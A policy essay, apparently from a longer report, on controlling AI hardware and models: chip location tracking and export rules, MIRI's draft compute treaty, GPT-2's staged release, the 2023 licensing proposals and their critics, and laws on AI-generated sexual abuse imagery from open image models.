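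The same rule formally repealed an American export control on model weights that dated from January 2025 and that officials had never enforced.

### Finding exported chips

Identity checks don't help if a buyer smuggles the chips to another country. American authorities believe billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips have reached Chinese buyers through intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, is meant to expose such diversion. A House committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026.

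*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the revised bill, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported advanced chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism could be software, hardware or periodic visits by an auditor. Rehman objects that smugglers could move the chips around if they know when the auditor is coming. The bill does not cover machines that stay in the United States. It also requires neither location-tracking technology nor a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

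The strictest option would have the chip answer pings from computers at known places. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the delay puts an upper limit on the distance. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and in practice nearer, since signals in optical cable travel at about two-thirds the speed of light. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but not closer. The chip must sign its answers with a key that the owner can't copy, or another machine could answer for it.

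The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether this is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet them, but put nothing in writing.

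Nvidia's later behaviour supports Foster. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the company will require "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for American government audits. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, but the act wasn't yet law.

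Fleet Intelligence records much more than location. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, lists how busy each chip is, its temperature and power use, the traffic between chips, and the versions of the software that controls them. The customer's staff see these readings on a website that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware, and the software can't switch a chip off.

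The software also quickly became compulsory. Nvidia (2026) presented it as an optional tool for managing and optimising large numbers of chips. Nvidia then made it a condition of official partner status for cloud firms in Southeast Asia, and on November 30, 2026, about a year after first announcing it, extended the requirement to all foreign neoclouds. This resembles the pattern Stallman and Doctorow described, although so far it has affected companies that rent out chips, not people who own a computer.

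Some gaming cards can also be used for AI. The smuggled goods that investigators traced through Southeast Asia included chips from the AD102 family, which Nvidia uses in its GeForce RTX 4090 gaming card. The United States restricted exports of that card to China in 2023 because it was powerful enough for AI work. If the Commerce Department applies location checks to everything its export rules cover, some gaming cards sold abroad could be subject to them too.

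### Checks inside the chip

Fleet Intelligence can also use hardware to check that a system is what its operator says it is. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that Nvidia's two newest generations of AI chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can prove cryptographically that their components are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. This is remote attestation, which was at issue in the trusted-computing dispute and is now installed in data centres. The operator can read the open-source program that collects the readings, but can't forge the chip's signature.

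Some researchers want to go further, with chips that can provide proof of the kind of work they have done, for instance that they answered users' requests and did not train a new model. Neither the November export rule nor the Chip Security Act as described requires this. The act directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

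How much such proof would intrude on privacy depends on what the chip reports. The traffic between chips can suggest that a cluster is training a model without revealing any of the training data. But a system that had to recognise one forbidden model would need to examine the weights or the text, and it would face Doctorow's problem because a user could disguise either one. Checks on the amount and type of computing are therefore less intrusive and harder to evade than checks on content.

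### A treaty with a limit of sixteen chips

The most far-reaching proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The draft has no legal force, and Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

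The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a ban on post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10^23. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide would have to move the hardware into a monitored facility. In 2025 a cluster of that size cost about $500,000.

Developers of monitored models would give an international technical body their code, data and an estimate of the FLOP needed for training. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the training run on site. Facilities would have to show that their chips weren't doing prohibited work, and would close if they couldn't. Training below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission, and the technical body could authorise some specialised runs, for example in medicine. MIRI chose the thresholds to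 exclude most household and personal use.

An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, so sixteen perform 6.4 × 10^15. At that rate, the cluster would take just under five years to perform 10^24 operations. It would reach the 10^22 monitoring threshold in 18 days and the post-training limit in about six months.

Home users fall far below these thresholds. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so matching sixteen H100s would take 48 to 160 home computers. Fine-tuning a model takes roughly six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training examples. For a model with 8 billion weights and 10 million fragments, that is about 5 × 10^17 operations, or about 1/20,000 of the monitoring threshold. A PC with a third of an H100's speed could do it in about an hour.

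The cap would mostly affect universities and small companies. MIRI itself compares a 16-chip cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. Nvidia's standard server holds eight H100s, so a lab with two servers would be at the limit and would have to hand over its machines if it bought a third. A hospital that kept 24 chips on site so that patient records never left the building would also have to hand them over, even if it never trained a model. A film studio with a few hundred gaming cards for rendering might have to as well, if officials counted them as AI chips.

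Some critics think the limit is much too low, since sixteen H100s would take about 2,500 years to match the largest training runs, which use around 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But a higher limit would let people combine many unmonitored clusters, and nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues chose cautious figures. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes its numbers as best guesses.

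The treaty would limit which new models home users could get, even if it left their computers alone. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both exceed the treaty's training limit. People could keep copies they already had, but no developer could train another model on that scale. Better methods might make smaller models just as good, but the treaty would also restrict research into those methods.

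The draft treaty's limits on research are its most serious threat to free expression. They cover more efficient chips, ways of training across scattered machines, and methods that greatly reduce the computing power a general-purpose model needs. Officials could monitor such research or ban people from doing it and sharing the results. MIRI cites a precedent from American nuclear law, the "born secret" doctrine, under which some information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The 1979 order against *The Progressive* was based on that doctrine. A paper on a better training method also resembles Bernstein's academic paper, which the government conceded he could publish, much more than a file of weights does. An American court would probably find the research limits harder to accept than the limits on chips.

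### What a local model gives its user

The value of keeping personal machines outside these controls depends on what people gain from running a model at home, which is mainly privacy. People ask language models about illnesses, debts and divorces, and when the model is hosted, its provider receives those questions.

A court can override a provider's promise to delete those words, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted to preserve evidence of what ChatGPT had written. In May, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The order affected millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. The duty to save new chats ended that September,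 but OpenAI still had to keep much of what it had already saved.

The order required OpenAI to store the chats but not to publish them. It didn't cover business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. Hosted services can therefore offer strong privacy, though most ordinary users didn't have such a contract. People who run a model at home can decide whether to keep logs. A court can still demand any logs they keep, but they will know about the demand and can contest it.

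The second benefit is that nobody can take the model away. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, then restored it for paying customers after many users complained. A researcher who needs to repeat an experiment next year, or a small firm whose work depends on how one model behaves, can't count on complaints to bring a model back.

People who run a model locally are also free of the provider's content policy. A novelist can write a murder scene and a security consultant can test an attack on a client's network without a company closing their accounts. This freedom is useful to criminals too, and safety advocates have more reason to worry about it than about the other two benefits, privacy and permanence. Those matter just as much to someone whose model refuses to discuss pathogens.

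Running a model at home has drawbacks. The best models need far more memory than a PC has, and a careless user's machine may be easier to break into than a large provider's. Local use is also private only if the operating system and other programs aren't sending out data about the user. The journalist Markus Beckedahl quotes Doctorow as wanting devices that remain "honest servants to our will", and a machine that spies on its owner doesn't meet that standard even if it runs the model locally.

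### Whether personal machines stay exempt

Supporters of hardware controls reply that none of this is under threat. The November export rule starts at about 750 H100s, the Chip Security Act covers exported chips, and even MIRI's treaty would not restrict home PCs. They are largely right for now. But the exemptions depend on the assumption that dangerous models need large clusters, and two trends are weakening that assumption.

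Compute thresholds become harder to maintain as training becomes more efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that rate, matching a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 10^24 FLOP in six years. Faster chips would put that training within reach of smaller developers even sooner. A government that wanted to prevent unmonitored developers from matching today's leading models would have to keep lowering its thresholds, until they covered small companies and eventually enthusiasts at home.

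MIRI says its draft treaty would restrict research because better algorithms and hardware "lower the bar" for training a dangerous model. If scientists remain free to find methods that need less computing power, the chip limit has to fall, so the research limits would help protect the household exemption. A government could also accept that its controls will only delay the spread of an ability by some years and use that time to prepare defences. This would restrict liberty less than lowering the chip limit or restricting research, but its value depends on how much those defences would help.

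The other trend is that small models are becoming more capable. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, and controls on training do not affect weights that people have already downloaded. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the scores of leading models from six to twelve months earlier. Small models often do better on tests than in practical use, so the real gap is probably longer. Even with a two-year gap, an ability that worries officials today, when it requires a data centre, would soon be available on a home computer.

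If that ability were dangerous, data-centre controls would no longer help. The government would have to forbid people from possessing the file or require their computers to detect and block it. The second option is the watcher that Doctorow described, and the first would be hard to enforce without something similar. Some American states have begun passing laws to protect private computing, but these laws wouldn't make a dangerous model safer.

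People who care about open computing have a reason to accept some checks before a developer releases its most capable models. Checking the few companies able to train such models affects far fewer people than later trying to remove the weights from millions of PCs. This reasoning only supports checks on models whose release would add a serious danger, so it doesn't justify restricting a small model because a more powerful one might someday be harmful.

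## Staged release and the licensing proposals of 2019 to 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only a smaller version of it. This was the first prominent attempt to withhold a language model's weights for safety reasons, and it was voluntary. Four years later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to require developers of much more powerful models to get a licence.

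### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. It released the smallest, with 124 million weights, in February 2019, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) says the company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or fill social media with abuse. During those nine months OpenAI's staff studied the risks, and four research institutions tested the model under agreements with the company.

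The Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts, and the model produced propaganda fairly consistent with each ideology. Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI treated the small difference between the top two scores as a reason to release the largest version. It also means that withholding that version after August can't have prevented much, since anyone could already download the 774-million-parameter version, which was nearly as convincing.

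OpenAI's staff also watched forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. They found talk of misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no working code. They attributed the talk to press coverage of the announcement, and it had declined by May. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it couldn't know of every threat. Governments and skilled criminal groups were especially hard to observe.

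Meanwhile, a student in Munich reproduced GPT-2 but decided against publishing his version after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University also reproduced the model and published their version, partly to show that they could. A company that withholds a model gains only the time others need to build and release a similar one.

Most language researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to delay the full release of GPT-2, as Howard reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). They said the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of wanting headlines. Others called the delay a smart precaution, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The nine-month delay passed quietly, but that doesn't settle the argument, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had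 released everything in February. GPT-2's harmlessness is also weak evidence about more capable models, because GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing text reliably.

Later releases showed that staging can fail when weights leak. Solaiman recounts that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model before releasing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

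A staged release also lets the developer choose who tests its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose the early testers, because testers picked by the developer might fear losing access if they reported unflattering results. The licensing proposals of 2023 went further and would have let officials decide whether a model could be released.

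### What an applicant would have had to show

At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Sam Altman proposed a federal agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, as Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reports. Models would also have to pass safety tests before release. One possible measure of capability, according to the law firm Pillsbury, is whether a model could help create new biological agents. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, suggested copying the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by requiring developers to prove that a model's benefits outweighed its harms.

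*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) made the fullest licensing proposal. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It proposed that experts, companies and civil society write safety standards, and that developers register with regulators and report to them so that officials could see what they were building. To get developers to follow the standards, a government could rely on voluntary certification, let an authority fine them, or require licences. The paper argued that licences were justified only if the evidence pointed to a risk of large-scale harm and milder measures looked inadequate, and that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive.

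A government could require one licence to train a model and another to release it widely. For the training licence, a developer might have to show that it could protect the weights from theft, had assessed the risks before starting and kept a register of safety incidents. For the release licence it would have to meet a set of safety standards. The ones that Anderljung and colleagues suggested would require a developer to:

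- test the model for dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons, and for how reliably it does what its developer intends
- give outside experts enough access and time to examine it
- choose a form of release that matches the risk
- keep reassessing the model afterwards, perhaps every three months, and be able to withdraw it quickly.

An open-weight developer could not meet the last condition once people had downloaded the weights, so Anderljung and colleagues advised against open release until it appeared safe enough. They would have placed no extra limits on a chatbot that could answer school-level biology questions. If an assistant could digest the scientific literature as well as a person, and real uncertainty remained although no severe risk had been found, they suggested keeping the weights from high-risk recipients and monitoring the model for perhaps a year. Nobody can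 keep a public download from high-risk recipients, so uncertainty alone could have been enough to rule out open release.

Anderljung and colleagues left open which agency would decide. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a new independent oversight body. Their one-page framework, published by Blumenthal's office, covered companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. A company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants.

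The senators set no numerical threshold. Even the Center for AI Policy's supportive *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* said the eventual bill must specify which systems needed a licence. Anderljung and colleagues discussed 10^26 FLOP as one possible threshold, which might fall over time as training became more efficient. They also considered light rules for releasing the weights of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold, because someone could download such a model and train it past that point.

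### A developer who posts the file anyway

The scheme proposed by Anderljung and colleagues counted open release as a form of wide deployment. A start-up that trained a model above the threshold and uploaded the weights without applying for a licence would therefore have broken the law, even if it charged nothing and never ran the model for anyone. The regulator could have named it publicly, fined it or barred it from the market, with harsher penalties for the worst cases. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would also have let people harmed by a model sue its developer. It didn't mention open release, and because it referred to companies, it was unclear whether it covered university groups or lone programmers.

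These penalties could deter other developers within the government's reach, but they could not recall the released file. To stop developers from moving abroad, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the rules could apply to any model used in the country. A government could enforce this against a foreign hosted service by blocking it or fining its local business. Enforcing it against a downloaded file would mean acting against users, which again raises the problem of monitoring personal computers.

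The developer would have had rights against the agency too. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that a licensing law must clearly define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because that interest determines when the government owes the developer a fair procedure. The question matters most when officials refuse to let a company release a model it has already paid to train. Requiring a licence before training would reduce the risk of such a refusal, but officials would have to judge a model that doesn't yet exist.

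### Whether licensing gives a few companies too much power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, answered Anderljung and colleagues the same month in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He argues that because nobody can make a general-purpose tool incapable of harm, a regulator who insists on safety must withhold the weights from the public and allow only a restricted hosted service. The developer's own staff would still have the full model, and could fine-tune it, use it to build the next model faster and influence what millions of users read and believe. If AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing expect, Howard argues, a few companies could become more powerful than any state, and everyone shut out would try to steal the weights.

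Howard's worry and that of licensing's supporters both grow with the power of the models, so supporters can't answer him by pointing to how dangerous future models will be. If a model can help an untrained person make a pathogen, releasing it gives that power to thousands of strangers whom nobody elected or can inspect, whereas officials can at least find a company, audit it and take it to court.

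Licensing also isn't the only cause of the concentration that Howard describes. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private though no law requires it, so rejecting licences would not alone give the public full access. A training licence might provide some check on these companies, because officials could examine how a developer uses a model internally. Howard replies that the licensing board would then potentially be the most powerful group in the world. Anderljung and colleagues concede that a corrupt or authoritarian government could abuse the power, but they leave the necessary checks for others to design, which is a serious omission in a proposal to let officials decide who may build a technology.

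Howard would regulate harmful uses and protect sensitive equipment, such as machines that print DNA, instead of controlling models. He reasons that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This argument is reasonable for a model kept on the developer's own disk but weaker for one posted on a public website, since some of the people who download it will be beyond the reach of any law on use.

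His more promising claim is that people with full access would find and fix dangers faster than attackers could exploit them. This is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by field. A software company can release a fix within days, but a new vaccine takes months at best. Whether to fear a powerful company more than an anonymous stranger is partly a political judgement, so experiments will not settle it.

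### Whether licensing could work

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more practical case against licensing in June 2023, in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that a malicious developer would not apply for a licence, so a government would have to watch data centres for large training runs. As training got cheaper, it would have to watch smaller and smaller data centres. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that a developer could train Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, for less than $1 million. Licensing would gain at most "a few years of time", they wrote.

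The developers of Falcon, Narayanan and Kapoor's own example, used 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 60 days. Even at their full rated speed, the chips would have performed about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold, so Falcon would not have needed a licence. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer using as much computing power as Falcon's could match a model at the threshold after about five years. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem right about the limits of a fixed threshold, though governments could use those years to prepare defences.

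Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. Thousands of products would then share the same security flaws, and every employer might reject the same job applicant because they all used the same model. Those few companies would also have great influence over what counts as acceptable speech.

The warning that nobody could enforce the rule is in some tension with the objection that it would keep competitors out. Both can hold only if the rule stops law-abiding firms while others continue to develop models. Few criminals could afford to develop a leading model, so the developers most likely to continue are foreign companies and governments. Researchers can measure how many there are and how far behind they are.

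### Who would write the rules

Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and can hold long conversations with officials. Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine, argued that licensing would therefore favour them, and that they would shape the requirements to keep out new competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the lobbying for licences was already an example of it, and Howard pointed out that *Frontier AI Regulation* had many authors with connections to OpenAI and Google.

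Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the risk of regulatory capture and suggested independent experts, waiting periods before regulators could take jobs in the industry, and subsidies to help small developers comply. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules. A high licensing threshold would help more than any of these, because it would exempt nearly every small developer. But officials might widen the rules later, either because training had become cheaper or because agencies tend to expand what they regulate.

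Supporters also point out that governments already license airlines, medicines, banks and power stations. Altman's written testimony, quoted in *Certified Safe* (2024), described licensing requirements as "common in safety-critical and other high-risk contexts". These industries show that a licensing system can last for decades without stopping innovation, but not that it escapes capture by the companies it regulates. American aviation regulators let Boeing's own employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

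Drug approval is a weaker precedent for AI licensing than it first appears. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a licence that depends on the results of required experiments. They doubt that simply copying it would suit the most advanced AI, because officials would struggle to define the product and nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the risks. Patients take the same drug that the company tested, but a language model can gain new abilities after its test, when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to other software. If the weights are open, the developer won't know that this has happened.

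Regulatory capture is hard to prove, but researchers could test for it after a law had passed by counting new entrants and comparing the final rules with what the largest companies had asked for. Altman's position has changed. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him in May 2025 about requiring government approval in advance, he said it would be disastrous. That doesn't fit well with the theory that OpenAI wanted licences to shut out competitors, though it is also a reason not to put much weight on a company's support for regulation.

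### From licences to tests

Congress never enacted a licensing system. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act set out duties for developers of large models without requiring them to obtain a licence first. American proposals mostly moved towards incident reporting and outside audits under government supervision, the milder tools that Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* had recommended in 2023. A draft bill of June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require developers to publish their safety plans and undergo independent audits. In exchange, it would override state laws on AI models for three years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026).

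In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal revived the idea of mandatory testing before release in a separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, the bill would require developers of advanced systems to submit them to the Department of Energy's testing programme before deployment, and would penalise those who refused. The tests would check whether a system could be turned into a weapon and whether people could lose control of it.

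Two bills followed in July 2026. The Frontier Act would require independent evaluation and incident reports, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). If the AI Kill Switch Act covered open-weight models, it would effectively ban their release, because developers can't shut down copies that others have downloaded.

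By September, as Anthropic and others called for testing, Senate negotiators were discussing a power close to the one Altman had once proposed. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a plan to let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test developers' products and demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The government could also block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled the details, and Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable steps. President Trump said existing law was enough, which suggested he would not sign such a bill.

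If officials do nothing, a developer cannot release a model under a licensing law, but it can under a law that only gives officials the power to block releases. The difference is modest for a hosted model, which a court can order offline the following week. For open weights, an order that arrives after the upload is nearly useless, so the government would need advance notice of each release and time to test the model. Developers would then have to wait for a deadline to pass before publishing, which is still a prior restraint if courts regard weights as speech.

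## Open image models, sexual abuse imagery and bans on particular tools

The best-documented harm from open models comes from image generators. In August 2022 the London company Stability AI and its partners released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into an image. Offenders have since used it and similar models to make sexual images of children, and of adults who did not consent. Legislators have responded by banning particular images, tools and products, a much narrower approach than the licensing schemes of 2023.

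### What Stable Diffusion's release changed

Stable Diffusion was a file of a few gigabytes that ran on a gaming PC, while its rival, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, was a hosted model. Stable Diffusion's licence forbade using it to exploit children and its code included a filter for sexual images, but the filter ran on the user's own machine and nobody else saw the results.

Users could also fine-tune the model privately to imitate a painting style, show a firm's products or draw their own faces. Artists and hobbyists shared thousands of these altered versions, and offenders made their own. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that analysts examined one dark-web forum in December 2025 and found 202 models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims. The foundation is a British charity with legal permission to view and assess such material.

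In November 2022 Stability AI released a second version of Stable Diffusion, trained on data filtered to remove sexual images, but many users disliked the results and stayed with the older version. Runway, the company that had published the popular version 1.5, took down its copy in August 2024, though other copies stayed online.

### What investigators counted

The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, examined LAION-5B, a public list of nearly six billion links to images. Stable Diffusion's developers had used part of the list to train the model. David Thiel, who led the work, used software to compare suspicious images with the digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and child protection organisations checked the matches. In December 2023 he reported 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008.

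That is about one link in 1.8 million. The count is probably too low, because fingerprints only identify images that someone has already catalogued, and many of the links no longer worked. It also doesn't show how many of these images were used to train Stable Diffusion, or what its users later made. The publishers withdrew the list within days and released a cleaned version in 2024.

In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. It found 3,443 videos, up from 13 the year before, and put 65% of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images.

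The problem's growth rate depends on the measure. Reports to the Internet Watch Foundation that contained realistic AI material rose from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The number of images and videos rose by only 14%, according to the foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). If both years' totals include videos, still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. The figures are therefore stronger evidence of a shift to video than of rapid overall growth.

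AI material also still appears in only a small share of confirmed reports. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* gives 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds, so the 491 with realistic AI material were about one in 635.

These counts can be too low or too high. According to Desmarais's *Infinite violations* (2026), analysts label an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes or if the victim says it is. Sometimes they can tell only because they recognise the child and know that the scene never happened. As models improve, analysts will probably mistake more synthetic images for photographs. But one person can also make many pictures of the same child, and the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* cautions that its figures don't necessarily represent unique individuals.

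Children's own reports have also risen, though they are even harder to interpret. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary image editing.

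None of these totals counts the output of open models separately, and hosted models can do similar damage. According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), Grok, the hosted chatbot built into the social network X, contributed to millions of sexually explicit images of people who had not consented, including minors. After an international outcry, X announced new limits on the tool. Hosting didn't prevent the abuse, but one company could act against it for every user.

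### Three places to draw the line

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 concerns images, the British offence in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 concerns tools, and the European ban concerns products and their use.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law forbids | Publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI fakes, or threatening to | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made for creating child sexual abuse images | Marketing or using AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images |
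| Maximum penalty | Two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child | Five years in prison | €35 million, or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover |
| Status | Criminal offences since May 2025; removal duty for websites since May 2026 | Became law on April 29, 2026, but not in force as of August 25 | Applies since December 2, 2026 |

The official text of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, as of August 25, gave no start date for the British offence on tools for making child abuse images. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 seven key policing changes now in force* lists offences on "image generators" among those that have begun, but the law firm may mean a separate offence on "nudification" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the nudification offence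 in October.

The American law restricts personal computing least, since people may keep and run any model they like. It also doesn't cover someone who makes a fake but neither shares it nor threatens to. Britain covers that case with a different law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026, which made it an offence from February 6, 2026 to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one.

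Older American laws on child abuse imagery and obscenity cover the making of sexual AI images of children. But a federal trial court has suggested that the Constitution may protect private possession of wholly synthetic ones, and no federal law explicitly bans the tools used to make them.

### Telling a specialised tool from a general model

The British offence depends on a tool's purpose. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 applies to a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images, including programs, electronic information and services. A file of weights therefore qualifies if someone fine-tuned it for that use. Stable Diffusion, as its developers released it, should not qualify, even though offenders have misused it. This test avoids the mistake of Stallman's fictional government, which banned debuggers because people *could* misuse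 them.

A harder case is a model that someone has fine-tuned mostly for lawful adult pornography, but that can draw any sexual scene and is also popular with offenders. The Act doesn't specify whether the offence depends on the maker's aim or on what the model does best, and "facilitating" is a broad word. A court would probably look at the model's training images, its file name and how its maker advertised it. The American copyright law that the film studios used against Corley is more explicit. It covers tools that are primarily designed to break copy protection, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for that purpose. A similar list in the British Act would make it easier to predict what the offence covers.

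The European ban also has a purpose test, but it goes further. An official at Luxembourg's data protection authority, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026), says the rules concern what a system is for and how people use it, and do not ban the technology itself. According to Entrevue, the ban also covers services without sufficient protections against such misuse, so a general image generator can break the law by failing to prevent it.

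A hosted service can meet that requirement by checking requests and pictures, but the developer of an open model can only take precautions before release, such as cleaning the training data. The rule would be much milder if regulators accept reasonable precautions of this kind, but it could amount to a ban on open image models that draw realistic people if they decide that removable safeguards don't count.

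The AI Act's prohibitions apply even to the many free and open-source systems that are exempt from its other rules. But the Act treats a model on its own as a component of a system, so someone who posts only weights may have a defence that an app maker lacks. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the ban when it took effect and is accepting comments until January 8, 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

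### Who is exposed

Prosecutors under the Take It Down Act must prove that the accused published the image knowingly. If it shows an adult, they must also prove that the accused intended harm or that harm resulted. The British offence is tougher on the accused because prosecutors do not have to show that someone who possessed a tool planned to use it. For a defence, the accused must prove either that they didn't know what the tool was and had no cause to suspect, or that someone sent it unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone who downloads a collection of several hundred fine-tuned image models, one of them illegal and misleadingly named, would have to rely on the first defence.

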